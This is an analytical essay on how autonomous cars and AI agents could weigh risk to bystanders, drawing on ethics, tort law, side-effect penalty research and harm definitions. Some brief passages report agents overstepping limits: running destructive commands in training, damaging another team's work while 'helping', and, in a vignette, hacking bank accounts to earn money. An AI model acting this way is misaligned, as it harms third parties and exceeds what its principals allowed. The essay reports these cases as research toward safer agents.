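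That may be fair to an adult in a hurry. Geisslinger and colleagues accept that someone running for their life is different, and that a car often can't tell when this is happening. A young child is a harder problem, because the car might well be able to recognise one. Most people would excuse a six-year-old who ran into the road, but the planner can't, because it follows a rule against considering age, which also stops it from valuing a child's life more than an adult's.

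The formula may have another flaw, because its equality term can defeat one of its safeguards. Geisslinger and colleagues keep responsibility below 1 so that the car never endangers a responsible person for no benefit. Suppose the only other road user is a lorry driver who has run a red light and is at less risk than the person in the car. One extra unit of risk for the lorry driver, whose responsibility is r, adds (w_B / 2) × (1 − r) to the cost through the average term but subtracts w_E through the equality term, because the two risks are now closer. With the weights that Geisslinger later used, w_B = 0.53 and w_E = 0.12, the cost falls once r is above about 0.55, provided the worst possible harm stays the same. The car would then put the lorry driver in more danger even though this makes nobody safer. A lower cap on responsibility would prevent this.

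### What happened in 2,000 simulated drives

Geisslinger got the weights from an online survey of 247 people, most of them men in their twenties. Each answered nine questions about how to divide risk between two strangers. The mean weights were 53 percent for average risk, 35 percent for the worst possible harm and 12 percent for equality.

He then ran several versions of the planner through the same 2,000 scenarios and added up the harm scores from all the accidents. The selfish version minimised only the risk to its own car, and the baseline version ignored risk when it scored trajectories. None of the versions in the table had a maximum acceptable risk.

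| Planner | People in the car | Everyone else | Of these, pedestrians, cyclists and similar | Total harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 12.30 | 16.38 | 7.75 | 28.68 |
| Selfish | 8.97 | 6.57 | 3.41 | 15.54 |
| Average risk only | 9.32 | 5.58 | 1.58 | 14.90 |
| Equality only | 14.74 | 5.50 | 0.89 | 20.24 |
| Combined, with survey weights | 9.48 | 5.73 | 1.50 | 15.21 |

Compared with the selfish planner, the combined one reduced harm to pedestrians and cyclists by 56 percent and increased harm to its own occupants by about 6 percent. Harm to people in other vehicles, calculated by subtracting the fourth column from the third, also rose, from 3.16 to 4.23. In absolute terms, that increase was twice as large as the one for the car's own occupants. If the owner's choice to use a self-driving car creates the risk, other motorists seem to be the wrong people to bear more of it to protect pedestrians.

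The planner that minimised average risk did nearly as well for pedestrians and caused slightly less harm overall. Most of the improvement therefore came from counting strangers' risk at all, and the fairness terms added little. Setting a maximum acceptable risk mattered more. With a limit of one in 100,000, the combined planner's total harm fell from 15.21 to 12.00, a drop nearly ten times the gap between the selfish and combined planners. The limit makes a car give up some manoeuvres, which is roughly the effect Shavell wants strict liability to have on dangerous activities.

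These figures are rough. They come from few accidents, and many of the scenarios were deliberately difficult. The other vehicles also followed fixed paths, so one could rear-end a car that had slowed down, where a real driver would probably have braked.

For the same reason, Geisslinger couldn't test the responsibility term, the part of his planner that most resembles strict liability. He treats it as the planner's answer to the German rule about bystanders, and leaves open how far a car should use it. TUM (2023) announced plans to test the software on the road in a research vehicle called EDGAR.

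### The risk as other people see it

A self-driving car can predict with confidence that it will pass a cyclist safely even when the cyclist doesn't know what the car will do. In *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics*, Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026) built a planner that estimates the risk from both perspectives. The estimate from the car's perspective accounts for uncertainty about what the other road user will do, while the estimate from that person's perspective accounts for uncertainty about what the car will do, which may be much greater if the car is in their blind spot.

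One planner for self-driving cars has three settings. The egoistic setting minimises risk as estimated from the car's side, the altruistic setting minimises risk as estimated from everyone else's side, and the collective setting minimises the average of the two estimates. All three are also designed to keep the car close to its intended route and speed.

Tolksdorf and colleagues ran 683 scenarios of turning at junctions, merging and driving on a highway, with the other road users' uncertainty set to low, medium or high. Compared with the egoistic setting, the collective one raised the car's own risk by 7.5 to 8.7 percent and lowered the risk to each other road user by 8.4 to 22.3 percent. The altruistic setting did worst overall, because it put the car at much more risk without consistently making the others much safer than the collective setting did.

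In one example, a car turning left at a junction went in front of an approaching vehicle on the egoistic setting and waited on the other two. In another, a car on the collective setting had to merge into a line of traffic. It accelerated into a narrow gap if the other drivers could easily predict its movements, and otherwise slowed down and used a larger gap further back. Considering other people therefore doesn't always make a car slower, and at the junctions the collective setting reduced the average distance travelled by only about 1 percent.

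Tolksdorf and colleagues criticise the Munich planner for assessing risk only from the car's perspective and for ignoring differences in how badly a crash would hurt each party. The second criticism seems wrong, because the Munich planner's harm formula gives the cyclist a far higher score than the person in the car. The first is reasonable, but their own planner isn't yet based on data about how uncertain real people are. They chose its three levels of uncertainty by hand, and the other vehicles in their simulations didn't react to the car.

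### Would people buy a car that might sacrifice them?

Carmakers have a reason to program their cars to put passengers first if buyers want that protection. The best-known evidence that buyers do comes from six surveys that Jean-François Bonnefon, Azim Shariff and Iyad Rahwan ran for *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (2015), which *Science* published in 2016. In one, people rated the most moral way to program a car on a scale from 0 (protect the passenger at all costs) to 100 (minimise the number of deaths). They leaned towards minimising deaths, and expected real cars to do this less than they should. Yet for themselves they preferred a car that would protect its passengers.

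Bonnefon and his colleagues called this a social dilemma, because each buyer is tempted to rely on other people's restraint. Their respondents also disliked the idea of a law requiring cars to minimise deaths, and said they would be less willing to buy a self-driving car under such a law. Their reluctance could lead to more deaths if it delayed the adoption of a safer technology.

*Human Biases Preventing The Widespread Adoption Of Self-Driving Cars* (2021) reports that people who imagined travelling alone slightly preferred the car that minimised deaths, while those who imagined travelling with others preferred the car that protected its passengers. Since most cars carry only one person, the conflict between minimising deaths and protecting passengers may arise less often than the main finding suggests.

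Later work tested what people do at the wheel. Faulhaber, Dittmer and colleagues (2017), in *Human decisions in moral dilemmas are largely described by Utilitarianism*, put participants in a virtual car and made them choose between two lanes with different obstacles. In one version, participants could sacrifice themselves. They generally spared as many people as possible. This is some evidence that people accept the principle even when they are the driver, though it doesn't replicate the surveys, since participants were in no real danger and weren't buying a car.

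The surveys asked about a car that kills its passenger, which makes a car that divides risk fairly sound much worse for its owner than it probably would be. In Geisslinger's simulations, the combined planner was only slightly worse for its occupants than the selfish one. Buyers who reject a car that would kill them might accept one that keeps slightly further from cyclists.

Even so, the market is unlikely to produce the fairer car on its own. A selfish planner gives each buyer a little extra safety, while pedestrians, who have no say in the purchase, suffer more than twice as much harm. A rule that applies to every manufacturer, such as the German decree or the EU regulation, removes that temptation. Buyers also give up less under the equal treatment these rules require than they would have under the law in the surveys.

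### Letting the owner set the dial

Contissa and his colleagues proposed an "Ethical Knob" that would let passengers set a car's ethics. Its settings would range from putting the passenger first, through impartiality, to putting other people first, and the manufacturer would only have to carry out the passenger's choice. In a planner like Geisslinger's, turning the knob would mean changing the weights.

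The knob is attractive because it keeps others from deciding whether the passenger should die, which was the commission's worry about the car on the hillside. But turning it towards self-protection also decides what happens to pedestrians, who have no say in the setting. If the surveys are right about what people want for themselves, many owners would turn it that way and recreate the problem the rules are meant to solve.

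In Europe, the law already forbids cars to rank people outside below those inside. An owner could perhaps still choose between equal treatment and self-sacrifice, which is roughly what Kauppinen would allow. But Tolksdorf and colleagues' results suggest that full altruism may put the owner in much more danger while making others little safer. An owner who chose it would also be choosing it for any children in the car.

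Geisslinger and colleagues want some room for individual choice but also think that all road users should agree on the weights. These aims conflict, and agreement should take priority when setting the weight on other people's safety, because other people bear the result. Norbert Paulo and Lando Kirchmair go further, arguing in a book reviewed by Hölzer (2025) in *Enter Technico* that the public has to decide whom the cars should save. A personal setting makes more sense for comfort, or for how much time the passenger will give up to be safer.

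### What operators publish

Many people now encounter self-driving cars as taxis, so the company that runs them makes the choice about dividing risk that the surveys gave to buyers. Waymo's *Sharing The Road to a Safer Future* states that the company's engineers have always considered the safety of people outside the vehicle "just as much as those inside it". This stated principle matches the equal treatment that European law requires.

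Through December 2025, Waymo's cars drove about 171 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin and the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo reports that they had 82 percent fewer crashes that injured anyone, and 92 percent fewer that injured pedestrians, than average human drivers would have had over the same distance there. Pedestrians have gained at least as much as other people, which counts against the fear that these cars protect their passengers at pedestrians' expense. But the figures don't show what a Waymo car would do if it had to choose between protecting its passengers and protecting a pedestrian.

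Better estimates of injury could lead cars to treat people differently by age. Waymo (2024) described research that uses German accident records to predict injuries to pedestrians and cyclists more precisely, and noted that simpler models leave out a person's age, sex and size. Older people are more easily hurt, so a car that used age would probably keep further away from them. In an unavoidable crash, it would also steer towards somebody younger, which German law forbids.

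Outsiders can't easily tell how a car divides risk by watching it drive. Geisslinger found that the selfish and fairer planners took almost the same path in any single scenario, and that the difference showed up only over thousands. He suggests that manufacturers should disclose how their software meets ethical requirements, or that regulators should test it in a fixed set of scenarios. Lütge wants a neutral body to keep such a set and test cars before they go on sale. The set would have to include many ordinary situations, such as passing a cyclist with a lorry on the other side, because a selfish car can shift risk onto others by moving only a few centimetres each time.

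## How could the principle be written as a decision rule for other agents?

A self-driving car's planner can score each path by adding up weighted risks and take the path with the lowest total. An agent that moves records or adjusts a reactor could choose between methods similarly. For each method, including doing nothing, it needs to know what the principal would gain and lose and the expected harm to other people. Finding these figures is itself hard, so we assume for now that the agent knows them.

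### Five rules

A developer could give the agent any of these rules:

- Principal only: choose whatever leaves the principal best off.
- Negligence: do the same, but take every precaution that costs less than the harm it is expected to prevent. This is the Hand formula, applied before the act.
- Weighted harm: subtract λ times the expected harm to others from the principal's net gain, and choose the method with the highest result. The developer sets λ. At λ = 1, a dollar of harm to a stranger counts as much as a dollar the principal loses, which is full internalization.
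- No material risk: reject every method that leaves bystanders with more than a trivial risk, then choose the best remaining one for the principal.
- Screening: check whether the act is abnormally dangerous. If it is, go ahead only if an authorised person approves and someone has the means to pay for the harm. Treat all other acts under the negligence rule.

None of these rules should count a loss that is simply another person's gain in a fair bargain, like the higher price a car buyer pays.

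### The shared server in dollars

Suppose the overnight burst costs the firm $1,000 and has a 2 percent chance of crashing the shared server. A crash would cost the other customers, including the dental clinic, a total of $200,000, so the expected harm is 0.02 × $200,000 = $4,000. As a precaution, the firm can rent a separate machine, which costs extra but removes the risk. It can also leave its records where they are, at no cost and with no gain.

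The best choice depends on how much the firm gains from the move and what the separate machine costs:

| | Gain from the move | Extra cost of the machine | Firm's net gain from the burst | The same, minus expected harm | Firm's net gain with the machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variant 1 | $8,000 | $2,000 | $7,000 | $3,000 | $5,000 |
| Variant 2 | $8,000 | $5,000 | $7,000 | $3,000 | $2,000 |
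| Variant 3 | $4,000 | $5,000 | $3,000 | −$1,000 | −$2,000 |

The five rules then lead to these choices:

| Rule | Variant 1 | Variant 2 | Variant 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Principal only | Burst | Burst | Burst |
| Negligence | Separate machine | Burst | Burst |
| Weighted harm, λ = 1 | Separate machine | Burst | Don't move the records |
| No material risk | Separate machine | Separate machine | Don't move the records |
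| Screening | Separate machine | Burst | Burst |

In variant 1, the machine costs $2,000 and prevents $4,000 of expected harm, so only an agent that ignores the other customers would run the burst. In variant 2, the machine costs more than the harm it prevents, so even an agent that gives that harm full weight would run the burst.

In Variant 3, negligence and full internalization lead to different decisions. An agent following the negligence rule finds that the machine isn't worth its price, so it runs the burst. The firm gains $3,000 and the other customers lose $4,000 on average. An agent with λ = 1 doesn't move the records, because moving them would do more harm than good. This is a small example of Shavell's argument about activity levels.

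The difference disappears if giving up the task counts as a precaution. In variant 3, giving it up costs the firm $3,000 and prevents $4,000 of expected harm, so the negligence rule would require it. Courts seldom have the information to make this comparison, but the agent in this example does. A developer who chooses the negligence rule should therefore specify whether giving up the task counts as a precaution.

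### What a value of λ means

λ is the largest number of dollars that the agent will spend from the principal's pocket to spare other people one dollar of expected harm. The value at which its choice changes is

λ = (cost to the principal of the cheapest way to spare the others) / (expected harm).

In variant 1, the cheapest alternative to the burst is the separate machine, which costs $2,000, so the agent switches at 2,000 / 4,000 = 0.5. In variant 2, the machine is still the cheapest alternative but costs $5,000, so the agent switches at 5,000 / 4,000 = 1.25. In variant 3, giving up the move is cheaper and costs the firm its $3,000 net gain, so the agent switches at 3,000 / 4,000 = 0.75.

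Setting λ to 1 gives the best total result for the firm and the other customers. A higher value makes the agent spend more than a dollar to prevent a dollar of harm. At λ = 1.5, for example, it would rent the machine in variant 2, which costs the firm $5,000 and saves the others $4,000. A higher value may still be justified because the other customers never agreed to the risk. The odds in Kauppinen's lottery could also be read as supporting a weight as high as 4 where people may die.

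A developer may also want the agent to be more cautious about large losses than it would be if it weighed only expected harm. If the agent counted the $200,000 in variant 2 as $300,000, the effect would be the same as raising λ to 1.5.

The principal-only rule is the weighted-harm rule with λ = 0, and a very high λ comes close to the rule against material risk. But the rule against material risk needs a cut-off, and harms below it can add up. Suppose the developer treats any expected harm below $100 per task as trivial. An agent that does a thousand tasks a day, each with $90 of expected harm, could then do $90,000 of expected harm a day without breaking the rule. The weighted-harm rule avoids this because the agent counts the $90 every time. The rule against material risk is also too strict in some cases. If no separate machine were available, the agent would have to give up a move worth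 a million dollars to spare the others $4,000 of expected harm.

### When arithmetic is not enough

The screening rule gives the same results as negligence in the server example because the screen never applies. A crashed server does no physical harm, and moving data on a shared server is an everyday activity.

In the earlier chemical plant example, changing the reactor's settings quickly saved £30,000 but risked a £10 million leak, with an expected harm of £100,000, so any agent with λ above 0.3 would make the change slowly. If the quick change saved £150,000 instead, agents following the negligence rule or using λ = 1 would make it, because the saving would exceed the expected harm. But under the screening rule, an agent that judged the change abnormally dangerous would have to stop. The company owns only £4 million, so it couldn't pay for the leak without at least £6 million of insurance.

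If the person who approves a plan also keeps the saving, their approval is a weaker safeguard than requiring someone to pay for the harm. An insurer that would have to pay for the leak has a better reason to examine the plan, and could refuse to cover it.

### Counting a loss doesn't pay for it

In variant 2, an agent with λ = 1 counts the other customers' loss in full and still runs the burst. Over 100 such jobs, the firm would gain $700,000, and about two crashes would cost the others $400,000. With the separate machine, the firm would gain $200,000 and the others would lose nothing. The burst therefore produces $100,000 more in total, but it leaves the firm $500,000 better off and everyone else $400,000 worse off. The firm could pay for both crashes and still have $100,000 more than with the separate machine. If nobody makes it pay, the clinic and the other customers bear the loss, even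 though the agent weighed it correctly.

Insurance is one way to make sure the other customers get paid. A policy covering them would cost the $4,000 expected loss plus something for the insurer's expenses and profit. At a 20 percent markup, the premium would be $4,800, and the burst would still cost the firm less than the $5,000 machine. At 30 percent, the premium would be $5,200, and the firm would do better to rent the machine. This works only if the premium depends on the method the firm uses. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind proposal for governing markets in which AI agents trade with each other, includes insurance with risk-based premiums.

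They also propose requiring an agent to place a bond in escrow, an account that neither side controls, before it accepts a task with serious possible consequences. If an independent AI overseer found that the agent had acted maliciously or negligently, the money would go to an insurance pool or to whoever was harmed. At 5 percent interest, tying up $200,000 for a weekend would cost the firm only about $55, but a small firm may not have $200,000.

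The condition about fault is a bigger problem. The burst in variant 2 isn't negligent, because the precaution costs more than the harm it prevents. If the server crashed, the firm would get its deposit back and the clinic would get nothing. To have the same effect as strict liability, a bond has to pay out whenever the agent's act causes the harm.

A compensation fund could pay victims whom insurance and deposits don't cover, such as a clinic that can't find out whose agent crashed the server. Every firm that uses agents would pay into it. If the fee were flat, though, careful firms would subsidise careless ones, and no firm would save money by choosing a safer method.

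Tomašev and colleagues describe a charge that avoids this problem. In their example, many agents share a database, and one of them fills it with text that repeats what is already there, which makes everyone else's searches slower and less accurate. Agents would therefore pay a fee for each addition based on how closely it resembled existing entries, and the fee for text that was 95 percent redundant would be high. Tomašev and colleagues accept that repetition is sometimes useful, so the fee would need adjusting for each use. A charge like this makes an agent's owner pay for the harm, but it would compensate the people affected only if the proceeds went to them, for example through a fund.

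Once the firm actually pays for the harm, the agent must stop subtracting it, or the same loss is counted twice. If the firm in variant 2 has paid exactly $4,000 to insure the burst and the agent subtracts another $4,000 for the other customers, the burst scores −$1,000. The agent then rents the machine, even though it costs more than the harm it prevents. The agent should subtract only the harm that the payment won't make up for, such as the pain of a patient whose appointment is lost.

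### Penalties for side effects

Computer scientists have been working on a similar formula for about ten years. In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error to earn a numerical reward, and it has no incentive to protect anything the reward leaves out. A robot that earns points only for crossing a room quickly will knock over a vase in its way. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) points out that a designer may not be able to list in advance everything the robot should avoid damaging, and suggests penalising change to the environment in general or giving the agent a limited "budget" of impact. Its reasoning is that people have arranged the world to suit themselves, so accidental changes make it worse on average.

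Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, give the general form of these penalties:

reward = task reward − λ × (distance between the actual state and a baseline state).

The baseline is usually what would have happened if the agent had done nothing. The formula looks like the weighted-harm rule, but it penalizes change rather than harm. Lindner and colleagues imagine an agent that runs a chemical plant and is penalized for each kilogram of waste. It may then prefer a reaction that produces a little toxic waste to one that gives off a lot of harmless oxygen. No value of λ solves this, because a high value shuts the plant down and a low value lets the agent release the toxic waste.

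Later penalties used more sophisticated measures of change. In *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) penalised an agent for making states of the world harder to reach, so that breaking a vase drew a larger penalty than moving it. They also showed that a badly designed penalty can give an agent a reason to stop other agents from making irreversible changes. *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (2019) instead penalised changes in the agent's own ability to pursue a range of other goals. Neither measure fits the clinic case well. If the server is running again by noon, nothing has become permanently unreachable and the agent can do everything it could do before, but the clinic has still lost a morning of work.

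Doing nothing is not always safe either. Lindner and colleagues mention a car on a highway, which will probably crash if the agent controlling it stops acting. The weighted-harm rule has the same weakness if it always gives inaction a score of zero. A zero is right for records that can stay where they are, but wrong for an overheating reactor, where the agent must also count the harm expected from doing nothing.

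Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021), in *Be Considerate*, came closer to the principle by measuring what happens to others. They added other agents' expected rewards to the acting agent's reward, each multiplied by a "caring coefficient" that plays the part of λ. In one experiment, two simulated agents each had to make a box in a factory, and they shared a single key. The results depended on how much the first agent cared about the second:

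| Caring coefficient | What the first agent does | First agent's reward | Second agent's reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.011 | Leaves with the key | −24 | −123 | −147 |
| From 0.011 to 1 | Returns the key on its way out | −25 | −33 | −58 |
| Above 1 | Lets the other use the key first | −33 | −25 | −58 |

The first threshold comes from the same division as in the server example. The first agent loses 1 point by returning the key and saves the second agent 90, so the threshold is 1/90, or about 0.011. Even a very small weight on other people's losses can therefore prevent a large harm when the agent gives up little to prevent it. With a weight above 1, the first agent gives up 8 points so that the second can gain 8, and the total stays the same.

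A high coefficient for one agent can also hurt another. In another example, one agent loses 20 points whenever someone walks through its garden. If the acting agent gives the owner a coefficient of 10, it spends 50 points on a fence, which forces a third agent to take a longer route.

The basic formula from Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues rewards an agent for helping others as well as for not harming them. When the formula gave others' welfare a high weight, one simulated agent carried extra materials to the factory for the next agent, which could have fetched them with no more effort. The same paper also offers a version that penalises making others worse off but gives no credit for making them better off. This version is closer to tort law, but it would give an agent no credit when a free software fix benefits strangers.

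Research on penalties for language-model agents is at an early stage. According to *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026), most work on the side effects of such agents has focused on testing rather than training. But some training results are encouraging. In *RLVP*, Li and Shi (2026) trained a small model on command-line tasks and penalised it for destructive commands such as deleting files or dropping a database. It averaged 0.66 of these violations per task, compared with 3.71 for a model trained only to succeed. The penalised model also took about three times as many productive actions, so it hadn't simply become passive.

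Both models completed only about a tenth of the tasks, so we can infer little from the result about whether a highly capable agent could be equally careful without losing performance. Li and Shi separately tested a model with penalties but no reward for success, and it failed every task, since an agent can avoid all penalties by doing nothing. They conclude that penalties should apply to specific bad actions that a program can recognise. Such a check would miss the overnight burst, because the same copying command would be harmless on an empty server.

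Penalties can also work through instructions alone. Choudhury, Sarker and Zilberstein (2026), in *The Helpful Agent Problem*, told agents that they would gain points for each test of their own they passed and lose the same number for each test an absent team failed, in effect setting λ to 1. On tasks where the obvious way to help a colleague would damage the absent team's work, the share of favours that did damage fell from 44 to 24 percent, and the share of tasks on which the agents helped fell from 77.5 to 70.5 percent.

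Choosing λ is still difficult. Lindner and colleagues note that designers often start with a high value and lower it until the agent does something useful, but the agent may go straight from doing nothing to being unsafe. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) adjusts λ automatically, raising it after each bad outcome and lowering it after each good one, so that the rate of bad outcomes settles at or below a chosen target. Somebody still has to choose the target, and bad outcomes have to be reported to the system, which a clinic won't do if it doesn't know why its screens went blank.

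### When agents pay but don't change

SWARM is a simulated economy in which making agents pay for harm seems to have gone badly wrong. Aiersilan and Savitt (2026), in *Soft-Label Governance for Distributional Safety in Multi-Agent Systems*, filled it with several types of agent, such as honest, opportunistic and deceptive ones, that make deals in pairs. Each deal has a probability p of being beneficial. The expected surplus S for the pair and the expected harm E to others are

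S = p s⁺ − (1 − p) s⁻ and E = (1 − p) h,

where s⁺ is the gain from a good deal, s⁻ the loss from a bad one, and h the harm that a bad one does to others. The agent that proposes the deal and the agent that accepts it then receive

π_a = θS − τ − c_a − ρ_a E + w r_a

π_b = (1 − θ)S + τ − c_b − ρ_b E + w r_b.

Here θ is the proposer's share of the surplus, τ is any payment from the proposer to the other agent, c covers taxes and fines, r is the change in an agent's reputation, and w is the weight on reputation. The most important term is ρ, which is the fraction of the harm that each agent has to bear and plays the same role as λ.

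Aiersilan and Savitt raised ρ in steps from 0 to 1. Total welfare fell from +262 to −67, but the average probability that an accepted deal was harmful stayed at 0.315 at every step. The agents followed fixed scripts, so the charge reduced their earnings without changing what they did. Raising a flat tax on every transaction from zero to 30 percent also cut welfare, from 136 to 72, and the deals became slightly more harmful.

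This is a useful warning about charging agents that can't respond, but a weak argument against full internalization as a decision rule. In variant 3 of the server example, λ = 1 protects the other customers only because the agent compares its options and can drop the task. The scripted agents didn't compare options. In a companion simulation, Aiersilan and Savitt kept ρ at 1 but let the standard for accepting deals adapt. The deals became 34 percent less harmful, and welfare was 137 percent higher than with a fixed standard.

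The fall in welfare also comes in large part from how the simulation counts harm. In the formulas, each of the two agents bears ρ times the whole harm. If welfare is the sum of their payoffs, as the steady fall suggests, the total leaves out the harm to others at ρ = 0 and subtracts it twice at ρ = 1. It counts the harm once at ρ = 0.5, where welfare was +97. Since the agents behaved the same way at every setting, +97 is probably the best estimate of what their deals were worth to everyone in each case.

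Charging both agents for the full harm could also stop worthwhile deals if the agents could refuse them. With s⁺ = 2, s⁻ = 1, h = 2 and an even split of the surplus, a deal with a 0.315 chance of being harmful gives the pair a surplus of about 1.06 and does 0.63 of expected harm to others, so it is worth 0.43 overall. But each agent gains only 0.53 and is charged 0.63, so both would refuse. If each were charged for half the harm, both would accept. When two firms' agents create a risk together, the firms therefore need to agree on how to divide the charge, or each has to count the other firm's gain as well as the harm.

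## Can an agent find out what the rule needs to know?

The server example included a 2 percent chance of a crash and a $200,000 loss, but a real agent would have to find these figures itself. Some inputs are easy to find. The agent can learn from a log how busy the server is, and from a bookings page roughly how many patients the clinic sees. Other inputs are much harder, and for some there isn't yet a good method.

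### Worse off than what?

Most definitions of harm are counterfactual. They compare how a person fares with how they would have fared otherwise. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, turned this idea into a formula. The agent picks a default action, such as doing nothing. The harm of any other action is the expected amount by which it leaves someone worse off than the default would have. Cases where the person ends up better off count separately, as benefit.

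Their example is a disease that kills half of untreated patients. One treatment cures 60 percent of patients and has no effect on the rest. Another cures 80 percent and kills 20 percent. With either treatment, 80 percent survive. The first harms no one and saves 60 percent of the half who would have died, so its harm is 0 and its benefit is 0.3. The second saves 80 percent of that half but kills 20 percent of the half who would have recovered anyway, so its harm is 0.1 and its benefit is 0.4. An agent that gives harm twice the weight of benefit prefers the first treatment, which scores 0.3 while the second scores 0.2.

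Survival rates alone can't distinguish the two treatments, because nobody can observe what would have happened to the same patient untreated. The agent needs a model of how its action causes the result. Such a model is hard to build in medicine, but more feasible for a server whose capacity the agent can look up.

Richens and colleagues also prove that benefit minus harm equals the difference in expected welfare between an action and the default. So the choice of default makes no difference to an agent that weighs harms and benefits to others equally, but it matters if the agent gives harms more weight.

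The main rival is a causal definition. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) describes a military drone that bombs a refugee camp instead of the nearby camp of rebels who were about to kill all the refugees. On the counterfactual definition, the drone did the refugees no harm, since the rebels would have killed them anyway. Beckers and colleagues think it obviously harmed them. On their definition, an action harms someone if it causes them to fall below a default level of wellbeing, even if something else was about to have the same effect.

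The same disagreement could arise on the shared server. Suppose two firms' agents both plan an overnight burst, and either burst alone would crash it. The clinic will lose its morning even if one of them waits. On the causal definition, the agent that crashes the server first does the harm. The counterfactual answer is correct for an agent that can't influence the other, because waiting would spare nobody. But if both reason this way, both go ahead, so they should try to coordinate first. The causal definition seems the better guide to who owes the clinic afterwards.

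The causal definition depends on what people may expect. Beckers and colleagues think a waiter who gets no tip is harmed in the United States, where waiters rely on tips, but not in European countries where nobody expects one. The clinic pays for a working server, so that is the natural default in its case.

The judgment also depends on which options are considered. In another of their examples, a self-driving car is eight seconds from hitting a stationary car. Its maker assumes a driver needs ten seconds to take over, so the car steers into a safety fence and injures its driver, Bob. If the only alternative was a worse crash, the maker has a good defence. But Bob says the car could have alerted him and he would have steered around the obstacle. Similarly, an agent that never thinks of renting a separate machine will find little wrong with the burst.

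Sawant and Stensrud (2025), in *Counterfactual Harm*, show that some counterfactual comparisons rank options in a circle. They imagine three options for patients with latent tuberculosis and count only how many patients each option leaves worse off. Strong antibiotics do at least as well as no treatment, and weak antibiotics do at least as well as strong ones. Yet weak antibiotics leave at least two-thirds of patients worse off than no treatment would. Sawant and Stensrud therefore prefer comparing expected utilities. An agent can also avoid the circle by measuring every option against one fixed default, which gives each option a single score.

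### Several causes of one accident

Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, grade responsibility by how close a person's act came to deciding the outcome. If k other things would have had to change before the act became decisive, the person's responsibility is 1/(k + 1). In an election won by 6 votes to 5, each of the six winning voters has a responsibility of 1. In an 11–0 win, five other voters would have had to switch before any one vote became decisive, so each of the eleven has a responsibility of 1/6.

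Blame, in this sense, is the responsibility a person should expect to have, given what they know. *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond* (Chockler, 2016) illustrates this with ten marksmen who don't know which one of them will be responsible for a death. That marksman has a responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but each has a blame of 1/10. An agent choosing a method also doesn't know whether it will be responsible for harm, so blame is a more useful measure than responsibility at that point.

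Neither measure is suitable for dividing a bill. The eleven voters' responsibilities add up to almost 2. If a hundred agents run bursts at once on a server that fails when ten do, each agent's responsibility is only 1/91, so each looks nearly innocent of an outage that they caused together.

Finding out what happened inside a team of agents is difficult too. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025) reports that people often need a lot of effort to trace a failure to one agent and one step. The paper tests a language model on this task. The model reads the log all at once, reads it step by step, or repeatedly decides which half contains the mistake. This could help a court or an insurer after a failure, but an agent that hasn't acted yet has no such log.

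Ordinary people's judgements of causality depend on who chose the method. Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, told participants about a user who asks an AI system to make money, which it does by hacking bank accounts. Participants rated the AI's causal role at about 80 out of 100 and the user's at 42. When the user had ordered the hacking, they rated the user at 82 and the AI at 62. Adding the developer to the story lowered the user's rating but not the AI's.

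These are opinions about causes, and they don't settle who should pay. A jury that held the AI mostly responsible would be blaming something that usually owns nothing. In the overnight burst, as in the first story, the firm sets the goal and the agent picks the means, so people might assign the firm too little responsibility.

The agent can often choose without knowing who did most to create the risk. The clinic's loss counts in full whether that was the firm, the deployer or the developer. The agent needs to know mainly when it must choose who will be injured, or when several firms have to divide a charge.

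### Small chances of large losses

At the chemical plant, changing the reactor's settings quickly would save £30,000 but might cause a leak that does £10 million of damage. Suppose the agent puts the chance of a leak at 1 in 1,000 when it is really 1 in 100:

0.001 × £10 million = £10,000

0.01 × £10 million = £100,000

With λ = 1, the agent makes the quick change if it uses the first estimate and the slow change if it uses the second, so the tenfold error reverses its choice.

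The agent only needs to know whether the chance of a leak is above or below 0.3 percent, where the expected harm equals the saving. But even this takes a lot of evidence. Suppose the plant has made 200 quick changes without a leak. The chance of such a record is 82 percent if the risk per change is 0.1 percent, and still 13 percent if the risk is 1 percent. The plant would need about 1,000 changes without a leak to be 95 percent confident that the risk is below 0.3 percent.

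A rarer disaster can matter just as much. If the quick change also has a 1 in 100,000 chance of releasing a toxic cloud that does £10 billion of damage, that adds another £100,000 of expected harm. No plant's records could confirm a probability that small.

Researchers have made more progress in estimating how often a model itself misbehaves, because they can run it as many times as they like. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 from only 500 samples. They draw the samples from an unsafe model, which produces harmful answers more often, and correct for the difference. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) aims to estimate probabilities as low as 1 in a billion, for which plain sampling would take too much computing.

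These estimates are useful because an agent's own mistakes are part of the risk it brings to a plant or a server. But they don't transfer easily from one setting to another. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) estimated how often twelve models would use extreme amounts of computing resources, a risk close to the one on a shared server. The estimates varied a lot with the model and the kinds of prompts it received, so a developer's figure may be wrong for a particular customer. Testing a model also can't measure how often equipment fails, such as when a valve sticks.

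Language models can also estimate risks in the world directly. In *Scalable Delphi* (2026), models acted as a panel of experts and predicted how often other AI agents would succeed at cybersecurity tests. Their predictions were well calibrated, with errors of 1.6 to 4.1 percentage points. That accuracy is impressive when an agent succeeds 40 percent of the time, but it doesn't help with the reactor, where an error of two percentage points is nearly seven times the probability at which the choice changes.

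### What is a life or a secret worth?

The clinic's loss is mostly money, and the agent can estimate it from the number of appointments and the usual fee. Injuries are harder to value. Kauppinen suggests sorting harms into perhaps five classes, from death down to damage to replaceable property. A self-driving car would first make sure it kills nobody. If the chance of a death was negligible, it would minimise serious disabilities, and so on down the list.

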